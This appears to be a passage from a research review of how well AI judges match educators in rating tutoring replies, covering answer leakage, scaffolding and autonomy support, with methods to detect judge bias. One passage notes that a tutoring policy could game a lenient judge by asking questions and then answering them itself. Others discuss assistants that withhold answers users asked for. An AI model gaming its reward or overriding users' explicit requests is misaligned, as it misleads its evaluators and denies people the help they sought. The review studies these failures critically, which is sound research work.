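| Asks how many sandwiches Margaret needs | 4.59 |
| Asks why the student multiplied 24 by 2 | 7.47 |
| Asks how many croissants each sandwich takes | 7.66 |

The last reply points directly to the mistake. The reply above it scores almost as well, and Macina and colleagues describe both as pointing to the exact error, but that reply is about multiplying 24 by 2, which was correct. The question about the number of sandwiches also scores well, although the student has already answered it. In this example, the reward model separates questions from answers far better than it separates useful questions from pointless ones.

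Its training data may explain this. In about 3,600 of the pairs, the better reply was a teacher's turn that probed the student's understanding or focused on part of the problem, and the worse one was text from a reference solution. A model can get all of those pairs right by preferring any question to any solution. The other 4,500 pairs came from MRBench, where the better reply met more criteria. Locating the mistake is only part of what those criteria cover.

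The benchmark's results for tutors raise the same doubt. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters beat human teachers' replies in 64% of comparisons, the same rate as a LearnLM model tuned for education. But after reading a student's wrong attempt, the Llama model solved only 13% of problems, compared with 74% for LearnLM. A tutor can sometimes ask a good question without knowing the answer, but it will struggle to aim that question at the student's mistake.

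Neagu and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini scored 93.8% on 550 cases, but those cases came from the training data for Macina and colleagues' reward model, so the result does not independently confirm that judges can make this kind of distinction. Neagu and colleagues also based their rubric partly on MathTutorBench and on MathDial, the source of the pairs with reference solutions. They adjusted the rubric using chats that included some from MathDial.

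The 550 cases may have been especially easy. Neagu and colleagues describe them as a 15% sample, which implies a total of about 3,700. That is close to the number of MathDial pairs and less than half of the full training set. If the sample came from MathDial, GPT-5-mini mostly had to distinguish a teacher's question from a written-out solution. This is a useful minimum test for a judge, but passing it is little evidence that the judge can distinguish a good hint from a mediocre one.

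### Whether a turn leaks or scaffolds

Zhao and colleagues tested a judge that labels single tutor turns, with no second reply for comparison. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on the 180 turns that their three researchers had labelled.

| Criterion | Researchers with each other | Judge with researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the mistake | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Leaks the answer | 0.93 | 0.87 |
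| Scaffolds the next step | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Leaves the student something to do | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Softens the correction | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first column is Krippendorff's alpha. An appendix describes the second as alpha too, but it gives a range of 0.94 to 1.00 for the criteria other than scaffolding and actionability, which doesn't fit the 0.87 for leakage. If all the figures are alphas, the judge's agreement with the researchers was close to their agreement with each other on every criterion. Scaffolding was harder than leakage for both the judge and the researchers.

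The ceiling is probably too high. The 180 turns came from only 18 conversations, and the researchers refined the rubric by discussing their disagreements about them. They gave their final labels independently, but by then they knew the material and had settled many of the difficult cases. The result shows that a judge can apply a carefully worked-out rule about as consistently as the people who wrote it, but it doesn't show whether teachers would apply the rule in the same way.

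The judge's typical error was to give credit for a question that the tutor answered in the same turn. For example, a tutor might ask a pupil adding 1/2 and 1/3, "What size of piece fits into both? Sixths do." This looks like a hint, but it leaves the pupil nothing to work out. In the "supercritical" fluid example described earlier, the judge credited the tutor with scaffolding and with leaving the student something to do, but the researchers gave credit for neither.

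The judge correctly marked the same turn as a leak, because the tutor had given both the term and the explanation. It justified the scaffolding label by pointing to the question "Can you recall why?", but did not account for the disclosure when assessing whether that question still required any thought.

In that conversation, the judge and the researchers disagreed on three of fifteen labels, and the judge was more lenient each time. The third disagreement was over a turn asking the student to guess the name of a state of matter. The judge counted this as a real task, while the researchers saw it as recalling a word. One conversation can't show how common the error is, but Zhao and colleagues report that the judge was slightly more lenient than people on these two criteria.

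This leniency did little harm in their study, which compared how tutors treated different groups of students. If the judge is equally lenient towards both groups, the difference between them stays the same. The leniency would matter much more in training, because a policy could earn credit by asking questions and answering them itself.

### How much help a reply gives

Between withholding an answer and giving it away there are many degrees of help. Lee, Park and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini place chatbot replies on their five-level scale, which runs from minimal help through prompting, hinting and explaining to solving. As noted earlier, its kappa with the human labels was 0.53 on the held-out half of the sample, compared with 0.90 between the two human raters. The results for all 300 replies show where it went wrong:

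| Human label | Replies | GPT-4o-mini gave the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 7 | 4 |
| Prompting | 0 | – |
| Hinting | 2 | 0 |
| Explaining | 116 | 107 |
| Solving | 175 | 116 |

GPT-4o-mini mostly erred by understating how much help the chatbot gave. It labelled 57 full solutions as explanations, and only 9 explanations as solutions, so it missed about a third of the full solutions. If the error rates in this sample hold for the whole dataset, the chatbot solved the task in about 65% of its replies, not the 55% that GPT-4o-mini found.

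Whether a reply explains or solves depends on the student's task as well as the reply itself. Code that illustrates a search algorithm is an explanation if the student still has to adapt it, but a solution if it fits the assignment without changes. GPT-4o-mini saw only a little of the preceding conversation and had to answer with a single digit, which left it no room to reason. It is also a small, older model, and a current one might do much better.

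GPT-4o-mini also wrote the chatbot's replies, so it was labelling its own work. This might have made its labels more lenient, but there is no way to tell without labels from a second model.

If explaining and solving count as one level, the classifier and the raters agree in 296 of 300 cases on whether a reply gave a lot of help or a little. This is limited evidence, because the raters placed only nine replies at the low end. Lee, Park and colleagues meant to oversample such replies, but by the classifier's labels the sample contained nine, compared with about 13 expected in a purely random sample. The sample included only two hints, and GPT-4o-mini mislabelled both.

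### Whether the help suits the moment

A judge could get all of these labels right and still reward the wrong behaviour, because even a perfect hint is a mistake when the student doesn't need one. Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, TutorMoments, around this problem. It draws on one-to-one online sessions, averaging 54 minutes, in which volunteers and college students tutored American children in grades 2 to 7, mostly in maths.

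The teachers looked for moments to scaffold or to push for rigour, the researchers' term for demanding more of the student. One teacher marked each of the 1,536 moments, and several others then independently described the situation, the tutor's action and the result. The descriptions averaged 82 words.

The teachers were unanimous on whether a moment called for scaffolding 68% of the time, and on rigour 63% of the time. If three teachers judged each moment, any two of them would have agreed more often, about 79% of the time on scaffolding and 75% on rigour, because one of the three possible pairs still agrees when the teachers split two to one.

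The AI judge worked in several steps:

1. It read the transcript around the moment, together with the teachers' view of whether the situation called for scaffolding or rigour.
2. It wrote its own description in the teachers' three-part format.
3. A second prompt split the description of the tutor's actions into short statements, such as "The tutor asks the student to explain their thought process."
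4. A third prompt used those statements to decide whether the tutor had scaffolded and whether the tutor had pushed for rigour.
5. A separate prompt looked for phrases that suggested over-scaffolding. If it found none, the label was "no".

The researchers ran the teachers' descriptions through the same later steps and compared the two sets of labels. A language model therefore produced the teachers' labels too, though the researchers checked some of its work by hand. In one check of 200 moments, the model was right 94.5% of the time about whether teachers had described over-scaffolding.

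These results are from transcripts that the researchers set aside while revising the prompts. Over-scaffolding counts here if at least one teacher mentioned it.

| Judge | Scaffolding, F1 | Rigour, recall | Rigour, F1 | Over-scaffolding, recall | Over-scaffolding, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
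| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

All four models found scaffolding easily. On the other two labels, rigour and over-scaffolding, they differed mainly in how much they missed. When they reported either one, they were right 72% to 79% of the time. But Claude Opus 4.8 missed 32% of the over-scaffolding that teachers had mentioned, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 64%. Zhang and colleagues developed the prompts mainly with a Claude model, so some of this gap may come from the prompts rather than the models' ability.

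F1 also makes the scaffolding result look better than it is, because scaffolding was common. The recall figures fit a held-out set with 570 cases of scaffolding, 319 of rigour and 345 of over-scaffolding. If that set contained about half of the 1,536 moments, a judge that always answered "yes" would score surprisingly well:

| Label | F1, Claude Opus 4.8 | F1, always "yes" | Estimated kappa, Claude Opus 4.8 |
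|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Rigour | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Over-scaffolding | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

On this estimate, the GPT and Gemini models had a lower F1 on both of the harder labels than a judge that always answers "yes". They were still more informative than such a judge, because their positive labels were usually right. After correcting for chance, Claude Opus 4.8 is still clearly better at scaffolding than at rigour or over-scaffolding, and it does about equally well on those two.

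### From human tutors to AI tutors

Zhang and colleagues checked the judge on human tutors, then used it to score AI tutors, which may behave differently. When Claude Opus 4.8 tutored with a prompt explaining when to scaffold and when to push, the judge scored it as pushing for rigour without over-scaffolding in 83% of the moments that called for a push. If the judge recognised only 55% of real pushes, it must also have credited pushes that teachers would have rejected to reach that figure.

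Pushes from AI tutors may be easier to recognise. With the fuller prompt, the models mostly pushed by asking students to justify their answers, and they did so about three to five times as often as the human tutors. The judge could therefore be more accurate on AI tutors than the validation suggests, or it could overrate them. Finding out would require teachers to annotate some of the AI tutors' replies.

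### Do judges see the move but miss whether it fits?

Together, these studies seem to show that judges are better at recognising visible moves, such as hinting, than at recognising whether a move suits the student. This is plausible, because a judge can see the move in the text but has to infer whether the student is ready for it. It would be an important limit on using judges in training.

TutorMoments doesn't test this directly, because the judge already had the teachers' view of what each situation called for and only had to work out what the tutor did. Over-scaffolding comes closest to a judgment of fit, since it means more help than the student needed, but even there the teachers' view was a strong clue. If they thought a moment called for rigour and the transcript shows a string of guiding questions, over-scaffolding is the obvious conclusion. Without that clue, the judge might well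 have scored below 0.70.

The results for rigour don't fit the pattern either. Claude Opus 4.8 missed 45% of the pushes for rigour, a larger share than it missed of the over-scaffolding, even though a push like "How did you get that?" is as visible in a transcript as an over-scaffolded question like "What do we divide next?" But a tutor can also push by stepping back and letting the student work alone, which may leave little trace in the text.

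Noise in the teachers' labels could explain much of the shortfall. Teachers wrote about whatever struck them, and some were more inclined than others to bring up over-scaffolding. A teacher who didn't mention it may have disagreed with one who did, or may have been writing about something else. In a rough check using the published figures, Claude Opus 4.8 reported over-scaffolding more often when more teachers had mentioned it. It did so in 82% of the moments where at least two teachers had, 59% of those where exactly one had, and, on the same assumption about the size of the set, about 22% of those where none had.

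The same model's F1 falls to 0.50 if over-scaffolding counts only when at least two teachers mentioned it. The judge finds a larger share of these clearer cases, but any case it flags that only one teacher noticed now counts as a false alarm. Neither definition is obviously right, and a developer who reported only the 0.70 would give a very different impression of the judge from one who reported only the 0.50.

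The way the researchers pooled the teachers' descriptions also puts the judge at a disadvantage. They combined the comments of three or four teachers on each moment, and if the comments conflicted over whether the tutor had pushed for rigour, the prompt favoured "yes". The judge's single description then had to match everything that any of the teachers had noticed, and another teacher's single description would presumably miss some of it too. A fairer benchmark would score each teacher against the others, as in Calderon and colleagues' test.

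Models and teachers also describe lessons differently. For one long-division problem, the teachers wrote mainly that the tutor asked guiding questions and broke the problem into steps, while Claude Opus 4.8 listed each question about what to subtract, what to bring down, and what to divide next. In early versions, an older Claude model judged the outcome of a moment negatively at any sign of confusion, while the teachers tended to note small signs of progress. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about which details matter, even when the judge and the teachers interpret the events the same way.

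More of the evidence fits a narrower explanation, which is that judges are better at recognising that a tutor has asked a question than at working out what the question leaves the student to do. The reward model gave a high score to a question about a step the student had got right. The judge in Zhao and colleagues' study credited a question the tutor had already answered. The evidence on rigour also fits, because a push and a guiding question can look alike, and telling them apart means working out who is doing the thinking. The explanation is tentative because it relies on a few published examples and on different models.

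A developer could test the broader claim with the data that Zhang and colleagues released. The judge would read each session only up to the point where the tutor has to act, without the teachers' view, and decide whether the student needs scaffolding or a push. The developer could then compare its answers with the teachers' majority vote. On all 998 moments with a majority, a judge that always chose scaffolding would be right 74% of the time. The balanced set of 520 moments that the researchers used to score AI tutors would be a better test, because the same strategy would score only 50%.

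## Judging support for a user's autonomy outside lessons

A teacher choosing between a hint and a harder question assumes that the learner should do the thinking, but a general assistant can't assume this about an adult. A carpenter in the middle of a job has a good reason to ask for the answer, and an assistant that gives a hint instead overrules the carpenter's choice. If a developer wants an assistant to help people reason for themselves, the AI judge has to recognise when a direct answer respects the user more than a hint does.

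### What autonomy-supportive teaching involves

Self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, holds that people need autonomy, competence and a sense of connection to others. In this theory, people are autonomous when they act for reasons they accept as their own, so they can get a lot of help and still be autonomous. *Autonomy-Supportive Teaching in Medicine*, written for people who train doctors, lists the main behaviours: offering choices, sharing the information learners need to decide well, giving reasons for suggestions, acknowledging how learners feel about the options, and encouraging them to find their own solutions. Only the last of these is a reason to withhold an answer, and sharing information can be a reason to give one.

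According to *Is the practice of autonomy support the missing element in teacher training*, controlling teachers often use commands and phrases like "you must", put students under pressure, and don't offer choices or reasons. A tutor can do all of this while withholding an answer. The refusal in the fractions example sounds kind, but it gives the pupil no choice, reason or information, and it ends with an instruction ("Have another go!").

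A more supportive reply might be: "I can give you the answer now, or a hint that will make the next one easier. Which would you like?" The carpenter could then take the answer and the pupil the hint. But the offer wastes time if the carpenter has already said "just the number, please".

### Checks against trained coders

These ideas are specific enough for people to code. In *A classification system for teachers’ motivational behaviors recommended in self-determination theory interventions*, Ahmadi, Noetel and colleagues (2023) worked with a panel of 34 experts to classify what teachers do to support or undermine motivation. Software can detect some of these behaviors. *Use of automated coding methods to assess motivational behaviour in education* reports a correlation of 0.73 between observers' ratings of teachers and ratings based on a word dictionary. But that figure covers support for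 psychological needs in general, and it comes from teachers' speech.

*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) also applies the theory to chatbots, using GPT-5.4 to score four AI advisers on how far they supported or frustrated autonomy. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored best and Mistral-Medium worst. The scale comes from a questionnaire in which people report their own experience of a technology. But the study simulated the people seeking help, so the scores are GPT-5.4's estimates of what a person would have felt.

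No published study seems to compare an AI judge's autonomy-support scores for chatbot replies with those of coders trained in self-determination theory. The closest evidence comes from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change a behaviour such as smoking. Its coding manuals include a label for emphasising the client's autonomy, and trained coders already apply these manuals to chatbots.

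In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025), an automated coder had kappas of 0.63 and 0.58 with two expert annotators on what the counsellor said. These are respectable, but they cover all the counsellor labels together, so an automated coder could miss every instance of a rare label and still have a good overall kappa. The autonomy label can be rare. When trained coders read 16 transcripts for *GPTCoach* (2024), a study of an AI exercise coach, they used "emphasize autonomy" only six times. They agreed on this label 89.6% of the time, but its intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability on which 1 is perfect, was 0.45.

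*Rolling With Resistance* (2026) is closer to the carpenter's problem because it deals with clients who resist the counsellor's direction. Three people and an AI judge scored counsellors' replies on goal persistence (whether the counsellor keeps working towards change) and relational attunement (how well the counsellor responds to the client). The judge's weighted kappa with the human consensus was 0.38 for goal persistence and 0.54 for attunement. The three people hardly agreed with each other on goal persistence, with an average weighted kappa of 0.13, partly because one consistently differed from the other two. Two AI judges had a weighted kappa of 0.73 with each other on the same criterion. The AI judges may be more consistent than people, but they may also reflect only one of the several views people hold on the question.

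### HumanAgencyBench

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested general assistants on six behaviours that they argue support a person's ability to shape their own future. GPT-4.1 wrote the users' messages, and the researchers kept 500 for each behaviour. OpenAI's o3 model judged the replies, starting each at 10 points and subtracting points for faults, to a minimum of 0.

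| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Fault with the largest deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asks for advice but leaves out a crucial detail | Asking nothing (−10) |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | States an unusual personal value and asks which option to take | Pressing the user to drop the value (−5) |
| Correct Misinformation | Sends a paragraph with one false claim in it | Treating the claim as fact (−10) |
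| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | Making the decision (−8) |
| Encourage Learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | Giving the answer (−7) |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Treats the assistant as a friend, mentor or therapist | Agreeing to the relationship (−7) |

Encourage Learning is the closest to tutoring. In one test, a user's Python script removes too many duplicate lines, and the user asks for help finding the mistake without being given corrected code. A reply loses 7 points for giving the answer, 5 for a method that leaves the user nothing to think about, 4 for asking no guiding questions, 4 for not explaining the necessary background, 2 for suggesting no way to continue learning, and 2 for being confusing.

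This rubric correctly penalizes empty refusals. "Have another go!" would lose 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 points and score 0. But answering the carpenter with just "5/6" would also score 0, because it gives the answer and asks no guiding question. The rubric is appropriate only because every user in these tests has asked not to be given the answer.

Encourage Learning therefore tests whether an assistant does what the user asked. Many assistants didn't. The average score was 33.5%, and the typical reply explained everything and then stated the answer. The test doesn't check whether an assistant also withholds answers when nobody has asked it to, so an assistant that never gave a direct answer could score very well.

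Defer Important Decisions, by contrast, penalises assistants for following the user's request. In one test, a woman with early breast cancer describes two treatments, says she is exhausted, and asks the assistant to "just choose". An assistant that chooses for her loses 8 points. There are good reasons for this, but it means a judge must count either following or refusing the user's request as support for agency, depending on the test. Anthropic's models scored highest of any developer's on deferring decisions and lowest on avoiding value manipulation, a difference that a single "autonomy" score would hide. Sturgeon and colleagues say that developers should not use the benchmark's scores as training targets.

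### How far people agreed with the judge

To check o3's scores, the researchers recruited 468 crowdworkers through Prolific to rate 900 replies, with about five ratings for each. Across all six behaviours, o3 had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58 with the crowdworkers' average score, while individual crowdworkers had an alpha of 0.32 with the average of the others. This comparison is fairer than the one in *L2-Bench* because both figures measure agreement with an average.

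The judge and the crowdworkers agreed only a little better than chance on Encourage Learning, the behaviour most relevant to a teaching principle. Sturgeon and colleagues report an alpha of 0.29 for it (95% interval 0.15 to 0.42), the lowest of the six behaviours. The highest was 0.72, for Defer Important Decisions.

The crowdworkers' lack of subject knowledge may explain some of the disagreement. A rater needs to know some statistics to tell whether a reply gives away why a statistic falls when you add variables to a model. When the researchers looked through the disagreements, they tended to side with o3, though they had also written its rubric. But lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also agreed with each other least on Encourage Learning (0.63) and most on Defer Important Decisions (0.93). Some of this gap may be statistical, since assistants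 varied more in whether they deferred decisions, and wider variation tends to raise alpha. Judging how much thinking a reply leaves to the user also seems difficult in itself, as it was in the tutoring studies.

None of these raters were recruited as educators. Sturgeon and colleagues recommend that future studies have professional educators rate Encourage Learning.

### When students skip the hint

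Real students often don't want the help that a tutoring rubric rewards. Neagu and colleagues analysed 9,490 chats from nine datasets and measured "uptake", meaning how far students went along with the tutor's questions and suggestions. Their scale runs from 1, where the student follows the tutor, to −1, where the student overrides it.

Average uptake was between 0.59 and 0.80 in the four benchmark datasets, where many of the students were simulated. It was lower in most real deployments. Two chatbots designed to scaffold averaged 0.36 (English writing) and 0.30 (university science). A third averaged 0.68, but its dataset contained only chats selected for showing effective use. Two chatbots with no instructions to scaffold averaged about 0.

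More scaffolding was weakly associated with more uptake, with a rank correlation of 0.35 across the chatbots designed to scaffold and 0.31 across the other two. The cause of this link is unclear. When a student demands the answer and gets it, both scores fall. The AI judge also scored both measures in a single response, so one score could have influenced the other.

The finding that students often take the lead is fairly secure. Two people reviewed the judge's uptake scores and agreed with 79% of them overall. They agreed with more than 90% of the scores for chats where the student mostly led, but only 57% where the student followed the tutor while adding ideas of their own.

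Low uptake may mean that students are avoiding work. Neagu and colleagues cite research in which students who wanted to avoid work tended to ask chatbots how to implement things, while those who wanted to master the material asked about concepts. Low uptake may also mean that students are directing their own learning. They may know which piece they are missing, or may have already spent hours on the problem.

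A low uptake score isn't enough to tell which of these readings is right. In an example from the judge's instructions, a chatbot asks whether a student remembers how to calculate one component of a gradient, and the student asks for the general formula. This reply scores 4 out of 5 for taking over the conversation, but a sensible student who had forgotten the formula would ask the same thing. So might a student hoping to have the whole problem done for them. To tell these students apart, both an AI judge and an expert reading the transcript would need information from outside the chat, such as what the student is trying to achieve and what they have already tried.

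### Who the experts would be

Teachers are good at noticing when help has replaced a person's own thinking, but their training leads them to ask what the person would learn from a reply. That isn't the main question when someone wants a train time or a translated letter.

Counsellors have more practice than educators with adults who make their own decisions. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) shows how a developer could use them as raters. An addiction psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist practised on example transcripts, discussed their disagreements, and then coded 100 new transcripts without knowing who the therapist was. The researchers deliberately included 15 transcripts of poor practice. However, people usually see a counsellor because they are considering a change, unlike most people who ask an assistant for help.

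The remaining candidates for judging autonomy support are the users themselves. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, and only that person can say what they endorse. A developer could contact users a week later, show them the exchange, and ask whether they would rather have had an answer or a hint. This avoids some of the problems with immediate ratings, but people may justify whatever they did at the time. Agreement between raters also can't provide the usual human ceiling, because a second rater can't report the first person's wishes. The developer could instead ask the same person twice and see how often the answer changes.

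### What agreement on school maths can show

An AI judge that agrees with maths teachers can recognise some of the behaviour that matters outside lessons. If it can detect that "turn both fractions into sixths" gives away a step to a pupil, it can probably also detect when a reply to an adult gives away a step, which is useful when the adult has asked for hints.

The agreement is very weak evidence about whether the adult should get a hint. In MRBench, revealing the answer always counts against the tutor. The teachers in Zhang and colleagues' study marked moments for scaffolding or for a harder push, but these labels don't separate moments that call for a hint from those that call for a plain answer. A judge could match both sets of labels perfectly and still mark down every direct answer to a carpenter. An assistant trained with that judge would learn to treat all its users as pupils.

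A developer could test for this fault with little effort by writing three versions of the same everyday request, one asking for just the answer, one asking for hints only, and one not specifying. For each version, the judge chooses between a plain answer and a good hint. It should choose the answer for the first and the hint for the second, and for most everyday requests, checking this doesn't require an expert. A judge that prefers the hint for both is applying a rule against giving answers.

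Requests in which the person doesn't say what kind of help they want are the most common in ordinary use and the hardest to label. For such requests to a general assistant, no published study seems to have compared an AI judge's ratings with those of teachers or counsellors, or with the users' own later views.

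## Finding and correcting the judge's errors

Developers can often improve a judge that disagrees with educators, but first they need to know what kinds of mistakes it makes. In the earlier invented example of 200 tutor turns, the judge missed 16 leaks and wrongly flagged 16 clean turns. Telling it to be stricter might catch some missed leaks but would probably add false alarms. The developer will learn more by reading the 32 misjudged turns with educators.

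### Reading the disagreements

One workable procedure has five steps:

1. Sort the disagreements by criterion and direction, so that missed leaks and false alarms are in separate piles.
2. Ask educators to reread them without knowing which label came from the judge. Mix in some turns on which the judge and the educators agreed.
3. Decide for each turn whether the judge, the rubric or the educator was wrong.
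4. Correct whichever was wrong.
5. Test the revised judge on turns that nobody looked at during the first four steps.

Correcting a judge that is too harsh can make it too lenient, and vice versa. Many tutoring studies have found judges too lenient, but MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, found its judges too harsh. It uses 21 judges that each look for one fault, such as giving too much of the answer. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, report that only 24 of the judges' 4,002 flags on a test set were real faults. The team told many of the judges to pass borderline cases, and had most judges report a fault only if several repeated runs all found it. The judges then raised 88 flags, 43 of them real. They also caught all 570 severe failures that the team had prepared as a check, but those were unambiguous by design. Over-scaffolding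 is often a borderline call, so a judge told to pass such cases may miss much of it.

For step 3, it helps to start with the rubric. Suppose that nine of the 16 missed leaks are questions that the tutor went on to answer. The rubric covers these, so the judge was wrong. In another four, the tutor said "turn both fractions into sixths", and the educators can't agree whether that is a key step, so the rubric needs a ruling. In the last three, the educators notice on a second reading that the pupil had already found the step, so they correct their labels.

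There are two reasons to include turns on which everyone agreed. First, if educators recheck only the labels the judge disagreed with, agreement can only go up, even if they would have changed just as many of the others. Second, as *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out, a judge can agree with people on cases that the rubric doesn't settle. For example, both might rate a vague hint below a clear explanation that leaks the answer, although the rubric doesn't rank clarity against leakage. They could easily disagree on the next such case.

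Sometimes the educators' ratings are too inconsistent to use for correcting the judge. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had 20 teachers and an AI judge rate AI-written lesson activities. The judge gave all 120 activities it rated full marks on two of the four criteria, which looks like leniency. But the teachers, who rated 30 of the activities, agreed with each other about as often as chance would predict (overall kappa of −0.02), so their scores can't show what the right marks were. The teachers were much clearer in their written comments, where they often praised creativity and ready-to-use worksheets. The rubric barely covered either, so it was probably the first thing to fix.

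### Why the re-test needs new replies

Each revision can fit the prompt to chance features of the sample. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts on the same 100 replies, and each prompt would match educators 75% of the time in the long run. If the prompts make independent errors, the best of the ten will score about 82% on those replies, but about 75% on new ones. Similar prompts make many of the same errors, which reduces this effect. But a developer who also writes instructions to correct the judge's errors on particular replies will inflate the score further.

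In *Emergent Wisdom at BEA 2025 Shared Task*, Jain and Rengarajan (2025) describe a competition entry that may have overfit its development data. They repeatedly refined a list of telling words and phrases on that data. Their simplest classifier then had a macro F1 of 0.64 to 0.71 on the part of the data kept for validation. A larger system that used the same kind of cues scored 0.48 to 0.61 on the official test. Because the systems differed, overfitting may not explain the whole drop.

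New replies should also come from new conversations. If the development and test sets both contain replies to the same pupil in one conversation, the developer has already seen the pupil's mistake. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, a study of rubric repair outside education, Han and Kim (2026) kept all items from the same article or conversation in the same set. They also fixed the rubrics and judge settings before extracting the human labels for the test.

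A judge needs another test when its model changes, even if the prompt stays the same. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to one judge's model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day. The team investigated and concluded that the products had not got worse.

### Testing for known biases

A high average score doesn't prove that the judge is lenient, because the tutor may be good. The developer should include some deliberately poor replies and compare the share of poor replies the judge accepts with the share of good replies it rejects. *LLM-As-A-Judge* (Burleigh, 2025) describes a tutoring conversation that stopped after the student gave a final answer. The judge rated it "Good" because the tutor had not continued, mistaking a cut-off conversation for appropriate support. The developer could easily test for this error by cutting a few conversations short.

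Both people and AI judges tend to prefer longer replies. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which covers spoken dialogue, reports a length bias of 12.9% for people and 17.3% for AI judges. A fair test therefore uses pairs of replies that people rated equally good. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, when people called a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer reply 68.7% of the time. In tutoring, this bias would favour full explanations over hints. Agreement on MRBench might not reveal the bias, because Jain and Rengarajan found that longer replies there were more likely to have good labels. A more direct test is to add a sentence that repeats what the tutor has already said and see whether the score rises.

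When a judge compares two replies, the developer should show it the replies in both orders. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges comparing overall quality chose the same reply in both orders in about 70% of cases, whichever came first in 16%, and whichever came second in 5%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording inconsistent verdicts as ties, as Pal Chowdhury and colleagues did. If this produces many ties, the judge probably can't tell the replies apart.

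A judge may rate replies from its own model family higher because they are better, so testing for self-preference requires educators' scores too. Suppose the judge scores its own family's replies 0.6 points above the educators' scores, and other tutors' replies 0.2 points above. The 0.2 is general leniency, and the remaining 0.4 suggests self-preference. The tutors' names should be hidden throughout, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels showing who wrote a reply can bias the judge in both directions.

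An AI judge could probably do well by relying on surface cues, without working through any maths. Jain and Rengarajan's simplest classifier did well in development this way, relying largely on features such as reply length, question words and feedback words. They note that a rhetorical question like "Do you think this is correct?" can mislead the classifier into treating a reply as actionable.

A developer can test for this by editing replies by hand. Adding "Great thinking!" to the refusal in the fractions example leaves the teaching unchanged, so the score for guidance should stay the same. Changing the hint to "Can you find a bigger piece that fits exactly into both?" barely alters the wording but makes the question useless, so the score should fall. This kind of test would suit the judge that gave Zhao and colleagues' tutors credit for questions they had already answered.

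A test for one bias should control for the others. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) controlled for length by excluding pairs in which the worse reply was more than twice as long as the better one.

### Clearer rubrics, correct solutions and panels

The easiest fix is to rewrite the rubric, for example by splitting it into small facts that the judge can check one at a time. Han and Kim did this, then had a language model reword the clauses on which five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, the rewording raised the judges' agreement with each other (alpha) by 0.07 but made no detectable difference to their agreement with experts. Splitting the rubric without rewording it led to slightly lower agreement among the judges on two of the three datasets. The model that reworded the clauses had no access to the human ratings, so it may have given the clauses a clear meaning that the experts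 didn't intend. Educators who read the disagreements can explain what they meant by the clauses.

Giving the judge the correct solution has better support, including the gain from problem-specific rubrics in *MMTutorBench*. Jain and Rengarajan's judge instead wrote its own solution, looked for the student's mistake, inferred what the tutor was trying to do, and then chose a label. They report scores of 73% to 83% on 30 difficult replies, which match 22 to 25 correct answers. With so few replies, the 95% interval for 22 correct runs from 56% to 86%.

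One published example shows the risk of having a small model work out the solution itself. Each sandwich in the problem needs a pound of meat and a pound of cheese. The judge labeled the student's total of two pounds per sandwich as the mistake, but that total is correct. A developer who already has a checked solution should give it to the judge.

Panels of judges reduce random errors, but how many faults they catch depends on the voting rule. If a judge catches a leak 90% of the time and its runs are independent, five runs will all catch it only 59% of the time, while a majority will catch it 99% of the time. MagicSchool's unanimous rule therefore reduces false alarms but risks missing more faults. Repeated runs of the same model also share its biases. *Mitigating AI Risks in Computing Education via LLM-Driven Lecture Video Curation* (2026) used models from three companies for this reason,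 and accepted their average only if all three scores were within one point. Errors that all three models share can still pass this check.

### Training a judge on educators' labels

Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested both prompting and training in *DeanLLM* (originally *Dean of LLM Tutors*). Three researchers labelled 200 pieces of AI feedback on computer science assignments. Prompted judges did little better than chance (kappas from −0.02 to 0.08) on content quality, which includes whether feedback is specific and fits the task. Training GPT-4.1 on 100 labelled examples raised its kappa on content quality from 0.01 to 0.32. But training lowered its kappa on educational effectiveness, which includes whether feedback suggests next steps, from 0.52 to 0.46.

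The prompted judges did poorly, but their overall figures look better because pooling criteria can inflate agreement. Before training, GPT-4.1 had an overall kappa of 0.60, higher than its kappa on any of the three groups of criteria (0.01, 0.52 and 0.12).

Training on 45 examples with written explanations worked worse. On content quality, the resulting judge had an accuracy of 67.5% and a kappa of 0, which is what a judge would get by giving every piece of feedback the same score. It was still more accurate than every prompted judge.

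Roh and Bang (2025), in *bea-jh at BEA 2025 Shared Task*, had more success with explanations, using reinforcement learning to train a small model to write its reasons before choosing a label. They rewarded the model for the right label and gave it a smaller reward for confusing "yes" with "to some extent". When they also reduced the penalty for confusing "to some extent" with "no", the model started labelling most replies "to some extent".

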